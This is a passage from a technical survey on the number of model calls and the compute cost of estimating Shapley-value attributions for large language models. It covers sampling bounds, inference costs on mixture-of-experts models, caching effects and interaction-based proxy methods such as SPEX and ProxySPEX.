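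OFA samples only the remaining sizes, from 2 to n − 2. It draws size s with probability proportional to 1/√(s(n − s)), which favors extreme sizes less than KernelSHAP does but more than Leverage SHAP, which samples sizes uniformly. Li and Yu prove that OFA needs on the order of (n/ε²) log(n/δ) calls if |v| never exceeds a fixed constant. The best previous rate for Shapley values had an extra factor of log n. Here ε is the Euclidean length of the vector of all n errors, unlike in the Leverage SHAP guarantee.

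### Bounds that grow linearly with the number of players

Two later results removed the remaining log n. In 2025 Chen and colleagues analysed KernelSHAP, its unbiased version and Leverage SHAP in a single framework. They proposed a version of unbiased KernelSHAP whose size probabilities are the geometric mean of KernelSHAP's and Leverage SHAP's, and proved that it needs on the order of n/(ε²δ) calls. This is linear in n, but reducing the failure probability from 5% to 0.1% would take 50 times as many calls.

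Li, Yu and Low (2026), in *Adalina*, noticed that these probabilities are exactly the ones OFA uses, and that the modified KernelSHAP is a version of OFA that needs less memory. They traced the log n in OFA's bound to its proof, which limits each player's error separately and adds up n failure probabilities, like the Hoeffding calculation for permutation sampling. Their own proof limits the length of the whole error vector at once, using an inequality that doesn't depend on the number of dimensions. The bounds for a total error of at most ε now compare as follows, leaving out constants:

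| Estimator | Analysis | Model calls | Numbers stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| OFA | Li and Yu | (n/ε²) log(n/δ) | n² |
| Modified unbiased KernelSHAP | Chen and colleagues | n/(ε²δ) | n |
| Modified unbiased KernelSHAP | Li and colleagues | (n/ε²) log(1/δ) | n |
| Adalina | Li and colleagues | (n/ε²) log(1/δ) | n |

Memory matters little for a prompt of 1,000 tokens, where n² is a million numbers, but n² would be a trillion with a million neurons as players.

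Adalina is an adaptive version of the same estimator. For each sampled coalition S, it adds a positive multiple of v(S) to the running totals of the members and a negative multiple to those of the other players. Adding a constant to every coalition value leaves the Shapley values unchanged but increases the random error, because the estimator also multiplies the constant by these factors. Adalina therefore estimates the mean of v from the same sample and subtracts it.

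For the estimator without this correction, Li and colleagues prove that the total error is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ after

4 × n × D* × C² × ln(2/δ) / ε² calls,

where C is the largest possible |v|. For Shapley values, D* is the square of Σ 1/√(s(n − s)), with s running from 1 to n − 1. As n grows, this sum approaches the integral of 1/√(x(1 − x)) from 0 to 1, which is π. D* therefore tends to π², or about 9.87. For 100 players it is 8.12.

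The framework also shows when pairing helps this kind of estimator. Without the correction for the mean, paired sampling reduces the expected squared error whenever the average of v(S) × v(N without S) is positive. This is always true if v is a probability or a log-probability, because the two values then have the same sign. Once Adalina has subtracted the mean, pairing helps mainly when coalitions and their complements tend to have high values together. In an additive game, the two values have a fixed sum, so one is high when the other is low. The complement's value then adds no new information, and pairing doubles the expected squared error for the same number of calls.

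This result helps explain why earlier evidence was mixed. Covert and Lee could guarantee an improvement from pairing only for games that meet a condition on the covariance between the two halves of each pair. Mayer and Wüthrich prove that paired KernelSHAP never has a higher asymptotic variance, but they compare n pairs with n single coalitions, so the paired version uses twice as many calls.

### From a bound to a number of calls

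For 100 players with C = 1, ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and D* set to its limit of π², the formula gives 4 × 100 × 9.87 × ln(40) / 0.01, or about 1.46 million calls. The exact D* for 100 players reduces this to 1.2 million. If v is a probability, subtracting 0.5 from every coalition value halves C and reduces the number to 300,000. The proven bound for Adalina itself is much higher, at 15.6 million calls with D* = π² and C = 1, because its proof also accounts for errors in the estimated mean. Its expected squared error is still lower than that of the uncorrected estimator, apart from a term that soon becomes negligible.

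By contrast, Musco and Witter's smallest budget was 5n calls, or 500 for 100 players. At 500 calls, the bound for C = 1 allows a total error of 4.9, although the scores themselves can't add up to more than 2. Yet their estimates were often quite accurate. The formula for the expected squared error after T calls accounts for most of the difference. With the mean subtracted, it is at most

n × D* × σ² / T,

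where σ is the standard deviation of v over the sampled coalitions. In the worst game, where v is always 1 or −1, a typical total error of 0.1 takes about 81,000 calls. The bound needs 15 times as many because it has to hold with 95% probability. If σ is only 0.1, then 812 calls are enough for the same typical error.

Estimators that subtract more than the mean can do better still. In tests by Li and colleagues on decision trees with 32 to 3,072 features, Adalina did well for most of the attribution rules they tried, but unbiased KernelSHAP was sometimes much more accurate for Shapley values. Unbiased KernelSHAP subtracts an amount proportional to the size of each coalition, which removes some of the variation caused by having more players present. Neither this study nor Musco and Witter's tested a language model.

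Maximum sample reuse also saves less in some games than the worst case suggests. Suppose the value lies between 0 and 1 and the total error among 100 players must be at most 0.1. The Hoeffding bound for permutation sampling guarantees this by keeping each score within 0.01, which takes about 16 million calls. If no player ever lowers the value, however, the marginal contributions in any order are non-negative and add up to at most 1, so the sum of their squares is also at most 1. Applying the inequality of Li and colleagues to whole orders then gives about 1,480 orders, or 146,000 calls, which is fewer than the 300,000 for the estimator that reuses every call. The large theoretical advantage of reuse comes from games in which players repeatedly raise and lower the value.

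### Why shares shrink as players multiply

The bound that grows linearly with n holds for a fixed total error, but the scores usually get smaller as the number of players grows, so the same error matters more for long prompts. Suppose the full prompt raises a probability from 0 to 1 and all n players deserve equal credit. Each score is 1/n, and the length of the score vector is √(n × 1/n²) = 1/√n. With 100 players, the length is 0.1. A total error of 0.1 is then as large as the whole explanation, and an estimator could meet that guarantee by giving every player a score of zero without calling the model.

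If all n players share the credit equally, the score vector has length 1/√n. Keeping the total error at a fixed fraction ρ of that length requires ε to shrink as ρ/√n, so the number of calls, which is proportional to n/ε², grows as n²/ρ². If only k players share the credit equally and the rest have none, the length is 1/√k regardless of n, and the number of calls grows as n × k/ρ², which is linear in n for a fixed k.

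For ρ = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and a value between 0 and 1, the bound gives:

| Players | Calls if all share the credit equally | Calls if 4 players share it |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 36 million | 1.5 million |
| 1,000 | 3.6 billion | 15 million |
| 10,000 | 360 billion | 150 million |

These are worst-case numbers, and a small σ can reduce them greatly. The rate of growth stays the same unless σ also shrinks as players are added, as in an additive game with equal shares, where one order is enough for any n. But dividing a text more finely doesn't remove the interactions in it. If the variation in v stays the same and the credit is spread evenly, splitting a prompt of 100 sentences into 2,000 tokens multiplies the number of players by 20 and the number of calls by 400.

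The choice of players therefore affects the number of model calls as much as the choice of estimator does. An auditor who only needs to know which of 20 documents an answer depends on would waste many calls by scoring every token and adding up the results. Scoring tokens is practical only if the credit is concentrated on a few of them or the game has some other structure that an algorithm can exploit.

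### Lower bounds and close rankings

The minimum number of calls an algorithm needs is less clear. Musco and Witter note that n/ε observations are optimal in the worst case for general regression problems, so leverage sampling is close to the limit. That result concerns the fit of an arbitrary linear model, not the error of Shapley values in particular. Li and colleagues prove that their size probabilities minimise the bound within their family of estimators, but a different kind of estimator might do better.

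Even an additive game has n unknown scores, so fewer than n independent coalition values can't determine them all without further assumptions. An algorithm can use fewer if it is safe to assume that most scores are close to zero.

For an unrestricted black box, no method can guarantee exact values with fewer than 2ⁿ queries, and the same argument shows that none can guarantee every score to within a constant factor. Musco and Witter point out that if a single coalition has a nonzero value in a game otherwise worth 0 everywhere, its members' scores are nonzero. The bounds above therefore limit the absolute error or the misfit, not the percentage error in each score.

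A bound on the total error also doesn't show whether the error is spread across all the players or falls almost entirely on one. If the total error is at most ε, the difference between two scores can be off by as much as √2 × ε, so their order is certain only if the estimated gap is larger than that, or 0.14 for ε = 0.1. Suppose an auditor wants to know which of two sentences contributed more, and their true scores are 0.011 and 0.010. Even if the error in the difference could be as large as the gap, ε would have to be about 0.0007. For 100 players and C = 1, the bound then requires about 24 billion calls. Comparing only those two sentences directly would take far fewer, but a complete ranking requires many such comparisons at once.

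## What one explanation costs on a frontier-size model

To turn these call counts into computing time, an auditor needs to know what one call costs.

### The cost of one call

During a forward pass, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition for every token. Reading a prompt therefore takes roughly 2 × parameters × tokens operations. Attention, the step in which each token draws information from the tokens before it, adds a second term that depends on the length of the context. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Grouped-Query Attention for Long-Context Modeling*, give the attention cost of one token as 4 × L × h × d operations for each token of context, where L is the number of layers, h the number of attention heads per layer and d the size of each head. Summing over every position in a prompt of t tokens gives

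operations per call ≈ 2 × A × t + 2 × L × h × d × t²,

where A is the number of active parameters, the ones the model uses for any given token.

Doubling the prompt doubles the first term and quadruples the second. Attention takes more compute than the rest of the model once the prompt is longer than eight times the model's width, according to a rule of thumb in How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*. For a width of 8,000, that is about 64,000 tokens. The rule counts every pair of tokens, but each token in a language model attends only to itself and earlier tokens. Software that skips the unused half of the pairs raises the threshold to about 128,000 tokens.

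Many of the largest models use a mixture-of-experts design, which makes A far smaller than the total parameter count. Each mixture-of-experts layer replaces the large feed-forward network of an ordinary transformer layer with many smaller networks, called experts. A router scores the experts for each token and sends the token only to the few that score highest. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) explains that attention, the router and any shared expert still run for every token. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model from DeepSeek, has 384 routed experts per layer and uses six of them for each token, plus one shared expert. According to the company's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), this activates 49 billion of the model's 1.6 trillion parameters, or about 3%.

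The number of operations depends on the 49 billion parameters, but the hardware has to hold all 1.6 trillion in memory, which takes several chips. The times below are therefore in chip-hours and chip-years. Eight chips working for one hour count as eight chip-hours.

### A worked budget

Excluding attention, one call to a model with 50 billion active parameters takes 2 × (5 × 10¹⁰) × 10⁵ = 10¹⁶ operations for a prompt of 100,000 tokens (about the length of a novel). This takes 25 seconds on a chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, around 40% of the 16-bit peak of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip.

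Suppose the auditor allows 8 × n × log₂(n) calls. For both values of n below, this is within the 5n to 160n calls that Musco and Witter tested on tabular data. The last column uses the price of $2.50 per chip-hour that *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) assumes.

| Players | Calls | Computing time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 blocks of 1,000 tokens | 5,315 | 37 chip-hours | $92 |
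| 100,000 single tokens | 13.3 million | 10.5 chip-years | $231,000 |

Both rows use the same prompt and model, so scoring single tokens takes 2,500 times as much compute only because there are more players.

These budgets don't guarantee accuracy. For 100 players with equal shares, the worst-case bound requires 36 million calls, which would take 28.5 chip-years at 25 seconds a call. An auditor who uses 37 chip-hours therefore has to check the accuracy in some other way.

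The estimate of 37 chip-hours also assumes that every call processes the full 100,000 tokens, as it would if the auditor replaced missing blocks with filler of the same length. Deleting the blocks instead halves the average prompt length, because the usual sampling schemes draw small and large coalitions equally often. The estimate then falls to about 18 chip-hours.

Attention would add about 19 seconds per call in an ordinary transformer with 50 billion parameters and a width of 8,192.

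### The same budget for DeepSeek-V4-Pro

DeepSeek-V4-Pro has almost the same number of active parameters, so the first term comes to 24.5 seconds. Its attention is unusually large, with 61 layers of 128 heads, each of size 512. With ordinary attention, the second term would be 8 × 10¹⁶ operations, or 200 seconds per call.

DeepSeek avoids most of this by compressing the context. About half the layers merge every four tokens into one entry, and each token attends to at most 1,024 of these. The other layers merge every 128 tokens and attend to all the entries. Every layer also attends to the most recent 128 tokens without compression. From these settings, attention works out to about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations, or 5 seconds, including the step that selects the 1,024 entries. A call then takes about 29 seconds, the 100 blocks take 43 chip-hours, and the 100,000 tokens take 12 chip-years.

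Training takes about 6 operations per active parameter per token, because computing the gradients takes twice as much work as the forward pass. DeepSeek pre-trained the model on 33 trillion tokens, which comes to 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations, or about 770 chip-years at the same speed. Scoring every token of one long prompt would therefore use 1.6% of the pre-training compute. With the compute it used for pre-training, DeepSeek could produce about 62 such explanations, or around 155,000 explanations with 100 blocks each.

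Other open-weight models can take several times more or less compute per call. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card lists 104 billion active parameters out of 2.8 trillion, which about doubles the compute per call before attention. The model limits attention compute in another way, with 69 of its 93 layers using a form of attention whose compute grows only in proportion to the length of the prompt. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a base model that performs on par with V4-Pro's while activating 8 or 16 billion parameters, so a call takes at most 8 seconds before attention. That saving helps only when explaining the newer model, because scores computed on one model don't explain another's answers unless the two respond to missing text in the same way.

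### How many players a model contains

The following table applies the 29-second call to different choices of player in DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with the same 100,000-token prompt. The third column is based on one call per player. Leave-one-out scores need about that many calls, and without further assumptions, even an additive game needs at least that many.

| Players | Number | n calls | 8 × n × log₂(n) calls |
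|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences of 25 tokens | 4,000 | 33 chip-hours | 130 chip-days |
| Attention heads | 7,808 | 2.7 chip-days | 9 chip-months |
| Experts | 23,485 | 8 chip-days | 2.5 chip-years |
| Prompt tokens | 100,000 | 34 chip-days | 12 chip-years |
| Sparse-autoencoder features | 7 million | 6.5 chip-years | 1,200 chip-years |
| Neurons in the experts | 72 million | 67 chip-years | 14,000 chip-years |
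| Weights | 1.6 trillion | 1.5 million chip-years | 480 million chip-years |

A sparse autoencoder is a separately trained network that rewrites a layer's activity as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers use these features because they are often easier to interpret than neurons. The number of features depends on the autoencoder's size, which researchers choose. The table's figures are based on an assumed 16 features for each of the 7,168 dimensions in every layer.

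Explaining a single response with even one call per weight would take about 1,900 times the compute of pre-training. One call per neuron would take 9% of pre-training compute. A company with a large cluster could do that once, but not as a routine check. One call per feature would take a lot of compute but is possible, while the larger budget would take more than all of pre-training.

Scoring internal components takes much less compute when prompts are short. With a 1,000-token prompt, a call takes about a quarter of a second, so one call per head takes 33 chip-minutes and one per neuron takes about seven chip-months. One call per weight would still take more than 12,000 chip-years.

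An expert that the router doesn't select for a given prompt can still have a nonzero Shapley value. Switching off one expert changes the input to later layers, whose routers may then select experts that were idle in the full model. So although most experts do nothing for any one token, the idle ones can't simply be left out of the calculation.

### Parallel calls and batching

Sampled coalitions don't depend on one another, so many chips can process them at once. This shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computation. In the ideal case, 1,000 chips would finish the 37 chip-hours of the first budget in just over two minutes and the 10.5 chip-years in about four days.

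Batching, or running several prompts through the model together, makes better use of each chip, especially when the model is writing text. To produce one new token, a chip has to load the model's weights from memory, which takes longer than the arithmetic. All the sequences in a batch share a single load. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* estimates that the cost per token therefore falls in inverse proportion to the batch size, as long as memory speed is the bottleneck.

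Coalitions of a long prompt benefit less from batching. A chip processes all the tokens of a prompt in parallel, so 100,000 tokens keep it busy without any batching. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) points out that when the model writes a response to a long prompt, it also has to read the stored attention data for the whole context at every new token. Each coalition has its own stored data, so the coalitions in a batch can't share those reads.

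### Reusing computation for an unchanged prefix

The stored attention data is called the key-value cache. For each token in each layer, it holds two vectors, a key and a value, which later tokens use to look up information. If two prompts begin with the same text, the second can reuse the cache for that text. This technique, called prefix caching, can save a lot of computation when only the end of the prompt changes. *TabPFN-3* (2026) describes a model for tabular data that reads a whole training table as context before making a prediction for a new row. All coalitions of the new row's features share the same table, so caching it speeds up calculating Shapley values by several orders of magnitude.

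The players in a language-model prompt are usually spread throughout the text. In every layer after the first, a token's key and value depend on the tokens before it, so removing one token changes the correct cache for everything after it. The open-source serving system vLLM divides the prompt into small blocks and identifies each by a hash computed from its own tokens and the previous block's hash. A cached block therefore matches only if all the text before it matches too, as vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching* documentation explains.

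How much this saves depends on the estimator. For leave-one-out scores of 100 equal blocks, the cache of the full prompt covers everything before the missing block, which is about half of the text on average. For a random coalition that keeps each block with probability one half, the cache covers only the blocks before the first missing one, which is one block on average. The program could also store the cache of every coalition it has run and reuse the longest match. With 5,315 such coalitions, that would save only about 11% of the work, because each additional block that must match halves the number of matching coalitions.

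An auditor who scores only the last 20 of 100 blocks needs less computation. The first 80 stay fixed, so the chips process them once, and the parameter term of each later call falls by 80% or more. Hosted services pass on part of such savings. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model* lists Kimi K3 at $3.00 per million input tokens, or $0.30 if they are cached. A 100,000-token call costs $0.30 at the full price and $0.03 at the cached price, so 5,315 calls cost about $1,600 or $160.

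Several methods go further and reuse a document's cache even when the text before it has changed. *KVShareArena* (Shi, Zheng and Lou, 2026) compared them on five models with 4 to 30 billion parameters, on a scale where 0 means answering without the documents and 1 means recomputing everything. Reusing the caches and correcting only the token positions scored 0.63 on questions about scientific papers, 0.55 on other single-document questions, and 0.21 on questions that require combining several documents. Recomputing 15% of the tokens raised these scores to 0.87, 0.81 and 0.44. Most methods produced the first token about ten times faster than full recomputation. *KV-Repurpose* (Ikeda, Miyashita and Deguchi, 2026) also found that simple reuse works fairly well within a single document and poorly across documents.

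If the model encodes each document without seeing the others, the cache weakens the interactions between documents that Shapley values are meant to capture, so the resulting scores would be the Shapley values of a different game.

Exact prefix caching can change a model's response, although it is mathematically equivalent to computing the prefix again and vLLM's documentation says it won't change outputs. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that turning it on changed the generated text for 30 to 52% of prompts across three model families, while throughput rose by a factor of between 1 and more than 5. Computers round intermediate results, and a different order of operations can produce slightly different rounding. If two tokens are almost equally likely, that is enough to change which one the model writes, and the rest of the response may then diverge. DeepSeek wrote software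 for V4 that gives bit-for-bit identical results however the system batches its requests, so engineers can remove at least some of these differences.

### Long outputs, agents and closed interfaces

A value function based on the log-probability of the original answer needs only one forward pass per evaluation, even if the answer is long. The auditor appends the answer to the reduced prompt, and the model scores all of the answer's tokens at once. If v depends on a new response, the model must generate it one token at a time. Kimi K3's output costs $15 per million tokens, five times the price of uncached input, so 20,000 tokens of output cost as much as reading the 100,000-token prompt.

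Scoring a fixed answer is less informative for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. In the clinic example, the model might first write "Maria takes warfarin, and the clinic postpones operations for anyone on warfarin", and then answer "yes". If the auditor keeps this reasoning fixed and removes sentence C from the prompt, the reasoning still contains the rule, so the probability of "yes" hardly changes. Scoring the reasoning together with the answer would detect the removal, but it would mix the sentence's effect on the answer with its effect on the wording of the reasoning. To find out whether the model would have reached the same answer without the sentence, the auditor has to let the model reason again.

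Explaining an agent's behavior costs even more. An agent works through a task in many steps, such as searching, reading files and running code, and the result of each step becomes part of the context for the next. Removing a sentence from its instructions can change the first step and everything after it, so one evaluation of v requires a complete new run. Willison (2026) quotes figures from the testing company Artificial Analysis, whose evaluations cost an average of $0.94 per task for Kimi K3 and $1.04 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. At those prices, 5,315 runs would cost about $5,000 with Kimi K3 or $5,500 with GPT-5.6 Sol. Before each new run, the auditor would also have to restore any files or accounts that the agent had changed.

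Some closed interfaces return text without log-probabilities. The auditor can then record only whether the model gave the original answer, as a 1 or a 0, instead of the probability that it would. Suppose the probability averages 0.5 over the sampled coalitions and has a standard deviation of 0.1, as in the earlier example that needed 812 calls for 100 players. Ones and zeros with the same average have a standard deviation of 0.5, which raises the number of calls to 20,300. An outside auditor may therefore need 25 times as many calls as the developer for the same accuracy.

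### When the same prompt gives different answers

A language model usually samples each token from the probabilities it calculates. Computing the log-probability of a fixed answer involves no sampling. But if v is computed from a newly generated response, the same coalition can have a different value each time, and several of the properties that define the Shapley value can fail.

Suppose the clinic prompt has a fourth sentence, D, about parking, which has no effect on the answer. The model answers "yes" 10% of the time with none of the sentences and 90% of the time with A, B and C. Let v be 1 if the response is "yes" and 0 if not. When the auditor compares one response to ABC with one response to ABCD, the two responses differ 18% of the time, so D often appears to add or subtract 1. This violates the null-player property. Sentences A and B can get different scores by luck, which violates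 symmetry. And if the program reruns the model for each marginal contribution, it uses different values for the same coalition. The intermediate values then no longer cancel, so the scores don't add up to v(N) − v(∅), which violates efficiency.

The simplest remedy is to run the model once on each coalition, store the result and reuse it. The stored numbers form an ordinary game, and its Shapley values have all four properties. With 10 players, this takes 1,024 calls, compared with 10,240 if the program reruns the model for both values in every marginal contribution.

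But the properties then hold for the stored numbers, not for the model's usual behaviour. In the stored game, sentence D is generally not a null player, because some coalitions happened to produce a different answer with D than without it. With one response for each of the 16 coalitions, D's score has a standard deviation of 0.19, nearly as large as the true scores of A and B (0.2 each). A second audit with new responses could rank the four sentences quite differently, even though each audit's scores would add up perfectly.

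Averaging several responses per coalition brings the scores closer to those for the model's expected behaviour. With 100 responses per coalition, or 1,600 calls in total, the standard deviation of D's score falls to 0.019. Storing each coalition's average and reusing it also restores efficiency, which averaging alone doesn't do if the program draws new responses each time it needs a coalition's value. For 10 players, storing the average of ten responses per coalition takes 10,240 calls, the same as drawing a single new response each time, but the scores are less noisy and satisfy all four properties.

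When there are too many players to run every coalition, it is usually better to use each call on a new coalition than to repeat an old one. Let σ² be the variance of the expected values across coalitions and s² the variance of single responses around them. With m responses per coalition and B responses in total, the squared error of a simple sampling estimator is proportional to (m × σ² + s²) / B, which is smallest when m = 1. Repeats provide information only about the randomness of responses, while new coalitions also provide information about interactions. Repeats can be worthwhile if prefix caching makes them much cheaper than the first response, but most of that saving disappears with long reasoning, which the model has to generate again each time.

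An auditor can also set the temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are, to zero. The model then always writes the most likely token, so one call per coalition is enough except for rounding differences. This is the cheapest option, but it can change the behaviour under study. Moonshot AI obtained all of Kimi K3's published benchmark results at a temperature of 1. If the model answers "yes" 60% of the time at that setting, it may answer "yes" every time at zero. A sentence that lowers the rate from 90% to 60% would then appear to have no effect.

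## Proxy models that stand in for most of the model calls

A sampling estimator uses only the coalition values that the auditor has already computed. A proxy model uses them to predict the values of all the other coalitions as well. The procedure has three steps:

1. Run the large model on a fixed number of sampled coalitions.
2. Fit a cheap model, the proxy, to the results. Its inputs record which players are present, and its output is the coalition's value.
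3. Calculate the proxy's attributions, which takes no further calls to the large model.

*ShapleIG* (Rundel, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2026) points out that KernelSHAP and Leverage SHAP already work this way. Their proxy is an additive model whose coefficients are its Shapley values. Newer methods use proxies that can also represent interactions. Step 3 works only with proxies whose Shapley values a fast algorithm can compute, such as polynomials and decision trees.

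The number of calls a proxy saves depends on how simple the value function is. If the function is additive, n + 1 independent coalition values determine it for n players. If every coalition's value were a separate random number, the sampled values would contain no information about the rest, and no proxy could help. Between these extremes, a richer proxy helps when players interact. In *SurrogateSHAP* (2026), a proxy method reached an error of 0.010 after 512 calls on synthetic ten-player games with interactions of up to three players, compared with 0.085 for KernelSHAP. KernelSHAP did well in purely additive games.

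### Writing a value function as a sum of interactions

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler et al., 2025) uses a line from a film review as its running example: "Her acting never fails to impress." Removing only one of "never" and "fails" turns the praise into criticism. As a simplification, suppose a coalition is worth 1 if it contains both words or neither, and −1 if it contains only one, and that the other four words have no effect.

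No additive model can fit this game. Adding "never" changes the value by −2 before "fails" is added and by +2 afterward, so its Shapley value is zero, as is that of "fails". Leave-one-out gives each word a score of 2. Neither method shows that the two words interact.

The Fourier expansion of a value function does reveal it. It writes v as a sum with one term for every set of players T:

v(S) = Σ F(T) × (−1)^|S ∩ T|.

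The coefficient F(T) is the average of v(S) × (−1)^|S ∩ T| over all coalitions S. The factor (−1)^|S ∩ T| is 1 if S contains an even number of the players in T, and −1 if an odd number. The six words in this example give 64 coefficients, and the only nonzero one is the coefficient for the pair "never" and "fails", which is 1.

Every value function has such an expansion, with 2ⁿ coefficients, so rewriting the function this way does not by itself reduce the computation. It helps when the expansion is sparse, meaning nearly all coefficients are close to zero, because an algorithm then needs to find only the few large ones.

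The squared coefficients, excluding the one for the empty set, add up to the variance of v over all coalitions. The faithfulness (R²) of a shortened expansion is therefore the share of this variance that it keeps. In the clinic example, the three single sentences account for 72% of the variance, the three pairs for 23%, and the triple for 5%.

The coefficients also give the familiar scores. A player's Banzhaf value is −2 × F({i}), and its Shapley value is

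φᵢ = −2 × Σ F(T) / |T|,

where T runs over the sets of odd size that contain i. For sentence A, the coefficient of {A} is −0.125 and that of {A, B, C} is 0.075, so the formula gives −2 × (−0.125 + 0.025) = 0.2, as before.

### How SPEX finds the large coefficients

With 100 players there are about 79 million sets of up to five. SPEX locates the important ones without checking them individually, by borrowing a technique from digital communications:

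1. It gives each player a random string of eight bits and builds 256 masks from these strings. A Fourier transform of the 256 results produces 256 sums, or bins, and each coefficient falls into exactly one bin. If the expansion is sparse, many bins contain only one large coefficient.
2. It repeats the 256 masks with a chosen group of players flipped, so that those who were kept are now removed and vice versa. The coefficient of T changes sign if T contains an odd number of the flipped players. Over many such flips, the pattern of signs forms a signature for T.
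3. It takes the groups to flip from a BCH code, a standard error-correcting code. The decoder can work out T from its signature even if noise has corrupted some of the signs. This is certain to work when the number of wrong signs plus the number of players in T is at most five.
4. It does all this for three independent sets of random strings. Once it has identified a coefficient in one bin, it subtracts it from the matching bins in the other two sets. That may leave another large coefficient alone in its bin, so the decoder tries again. This exchange between bins and coefficients is called message passing.

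For 93 to 215 players, the code needs 40 flips. With the unflipped masks, that makes 3 × 256 × 41 = 31,488 model calls. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal et al., 2025) puts the requirement at about 20,000 calls for 100 players. The code's count grows only with the logarithm of the number of players, so 1,000 players take 43,008 calls. The masks are all fixed in advance, so the calls can run in parallel.

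Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on film reviews with DistilBERT, a small text classifier, and on two question-answering datasets with a Llama model of 3 billion parameters. HotpotQA requires combining facts from several articles, and DROP requires operations such as counting and adding. They measured faithfulness on 10,000 random masks per input:

| Task | Players | SPEX | Best additive model |
|---|---|---|---|
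| Film reviews | 64–127 words | 0.87 | 0.66 |
| Film reviews | 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| HotpotQA | 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| DROP | 128–255 words | 0.67 | 0.43 |
| DROP | 512–1,023 words | 0.55 | 0.48 |

SPEX was more faithful in every row, but at around 1,000 players the gain on the generative model was only 0.07, and it still left nearly half the variation unexplained. KernelSHAP did much worse than the additive models in the table, which were fitted to predict masked outputs.

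SPEX's expansions were short, averaging 118 coefficients for film reviews of 64 to 127 words. For the longest reviews, they averaged only 82, far fewer than the number of words. This fits the sparsity assumption, but SPEX can only recover coefficients that stand out in its 768 bins, so it could miss many small ones.

In one case study, Kang and colleagues changed the trolley problem, a moral puzzle, so that the trolley is heading away from the people on the track. The Llama model answered correctly only 11.8% of the time. SPEX assigned negative scores to many words in the last sentence, which warns that pulling the lever could cause strain. As a direct check, they deleted that sentence, and accuracy rose to 20.8%, even though the sentence supports the right answer.

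The algorithm has no accuracy guarantee. Kang and colleagues say it can fail if the value function isn't sparse, and they leave the theoretical analysis to future work.

### How ProxySPEX uses hierarchy

Butler and colleagues reduced the number of calls by assuming more structure. They observed that when a group of words has a large interaction, its subsets usually do too. For example, if three words have a large joint coefficient, the pairs and single words among them tend to have large coefficients.

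To measure this, they took the sets with the k largest coefficients, removed one player at a time from each, and checked whether the smaller set was also among the k. If the four largest coefficients belong to ∅, {1}, {2} and {1, 3}, the first three sets each score 1. The last scores 1/2 because {1} is among the four and {3} is not, so the average is 7/8. On 20 sampled inputs from a sentiment task and an image-captioning task, the average was consistently above 80%.

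That evidence is narrower than the claim about large language models, because it comes from DistilBERT and CLIP, which matches images with text, and neither generates language. The coefficients were also estimates from SPEX, since nobody can compute the true ones for inputs of this size.

Hierarchy matters because it suits gradient-boosted trees, a standard model for tabular data. Training builds many small decision trees in sequence and fits each one to the errors the previous trees left. Each tree chooses its splits greedily. It first splits the masks by the player whose presence makes the most difference on its own, then does the same within each branch. If two players interact and at least one also matters alone, the tree can split on that player first and the other next.

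ProxySPEX draws masks uniformly from all coalitions, runs the large model on them, and fits boosted trees to the results. It then computes the trees' Fourier coefficients exactly, working up from the leaves, which are constants. At a split on player i, the coefficient of a set T without i is the mean of the two branches' coefficients for T. The coefficient of T with i added is half the difference between them. Summing the coefficients across trees gives the full expansion, and keeping about 200 of them is enough to preserve its faithfulness. An optional last step re-estimates those coefficients by regression.

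The budgets were 2, 4, 6 and 8 times n × log₂(n) calls. Butler and colleagues chose this form by analogy with results on recovering sparse signals, which they say don't apply directly. They compared ProxySPEX with SPEX and with LASSO, an additive regression that sets small coefficients to zero, on four datasets:

| Dataset | Players | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 256–512 words | DistilBERT |
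| HotpotQA | 64–128 sentences | Llama |
| DROP | 256–512 words | Llama |
| MS-COCO | 60–85 image patches and words | CLIP |

The main text names Llama models with 8 billion parameters, but the appendix describes one with 3 billion. Either is far smaller than a frontier model.

ProxySPEX matched SPEX's faithfulness with about a tenth of the calls, and it was 15 to 25% more faithful than LASSO at the same budgets. LASSO stopped improving as the budget grew because an additive model can't represent interactions, however much data it has. ProxySPEX's speedup over SPEX was less than tenfold, about 3 times for DistilBERT and 5 times for CLIP, because fitting the trees also takes time. With a frontier model, the calls would take almost all the time, so the speedup should be closer to tenfold.

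SPEX would need 31,488 calls for the 100,000-token prompt with 100 blocks, which would take 219 chip-hours at 25 seconds a call. ProxySPEX's smallest budget is 1,329 calls, or about 9 chip-hours, and its largest is 5,315 calls, or 37 chip-hours, as in the earlier example. Butler and colleagues also applied ProxySPEX to attention heads and training images.

The greedy search would fail on the simplified "never fails" game. Coalitions with "never" have the same average value as coalitions without it, and the same is true of "fails", so splitting on either word alone brings no improvement. A tree would find the pair only by chance. Butler and colleagues found the same weakness in a synthetic test, where boosted trees performed poorly on ten random five-player interactions with none of their subsets present. SPEX doesn't need the subsets, so its extra calls provide some protection against this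 kind of failure.

### Correcting a proxy's bias

A proxy's Shapley values can be exact for the proxy and still wrong for the large model. If the proxy can't represent the value function, its scores may not converge to the true ones even with unlimited data.

RegressionMSR, the method introduced in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (2025), repairs this using additivity. If v̂ is the proxy, then

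φᵢ(v) = φᵢ(v̂) + φᵢ(v − v̂).

The method computes the first part exactly from boosted trees. It estimates the second part, the Shapley values of the residual, using maximum-sample-reuse sampling on the same coalitions it used to fit the trees.

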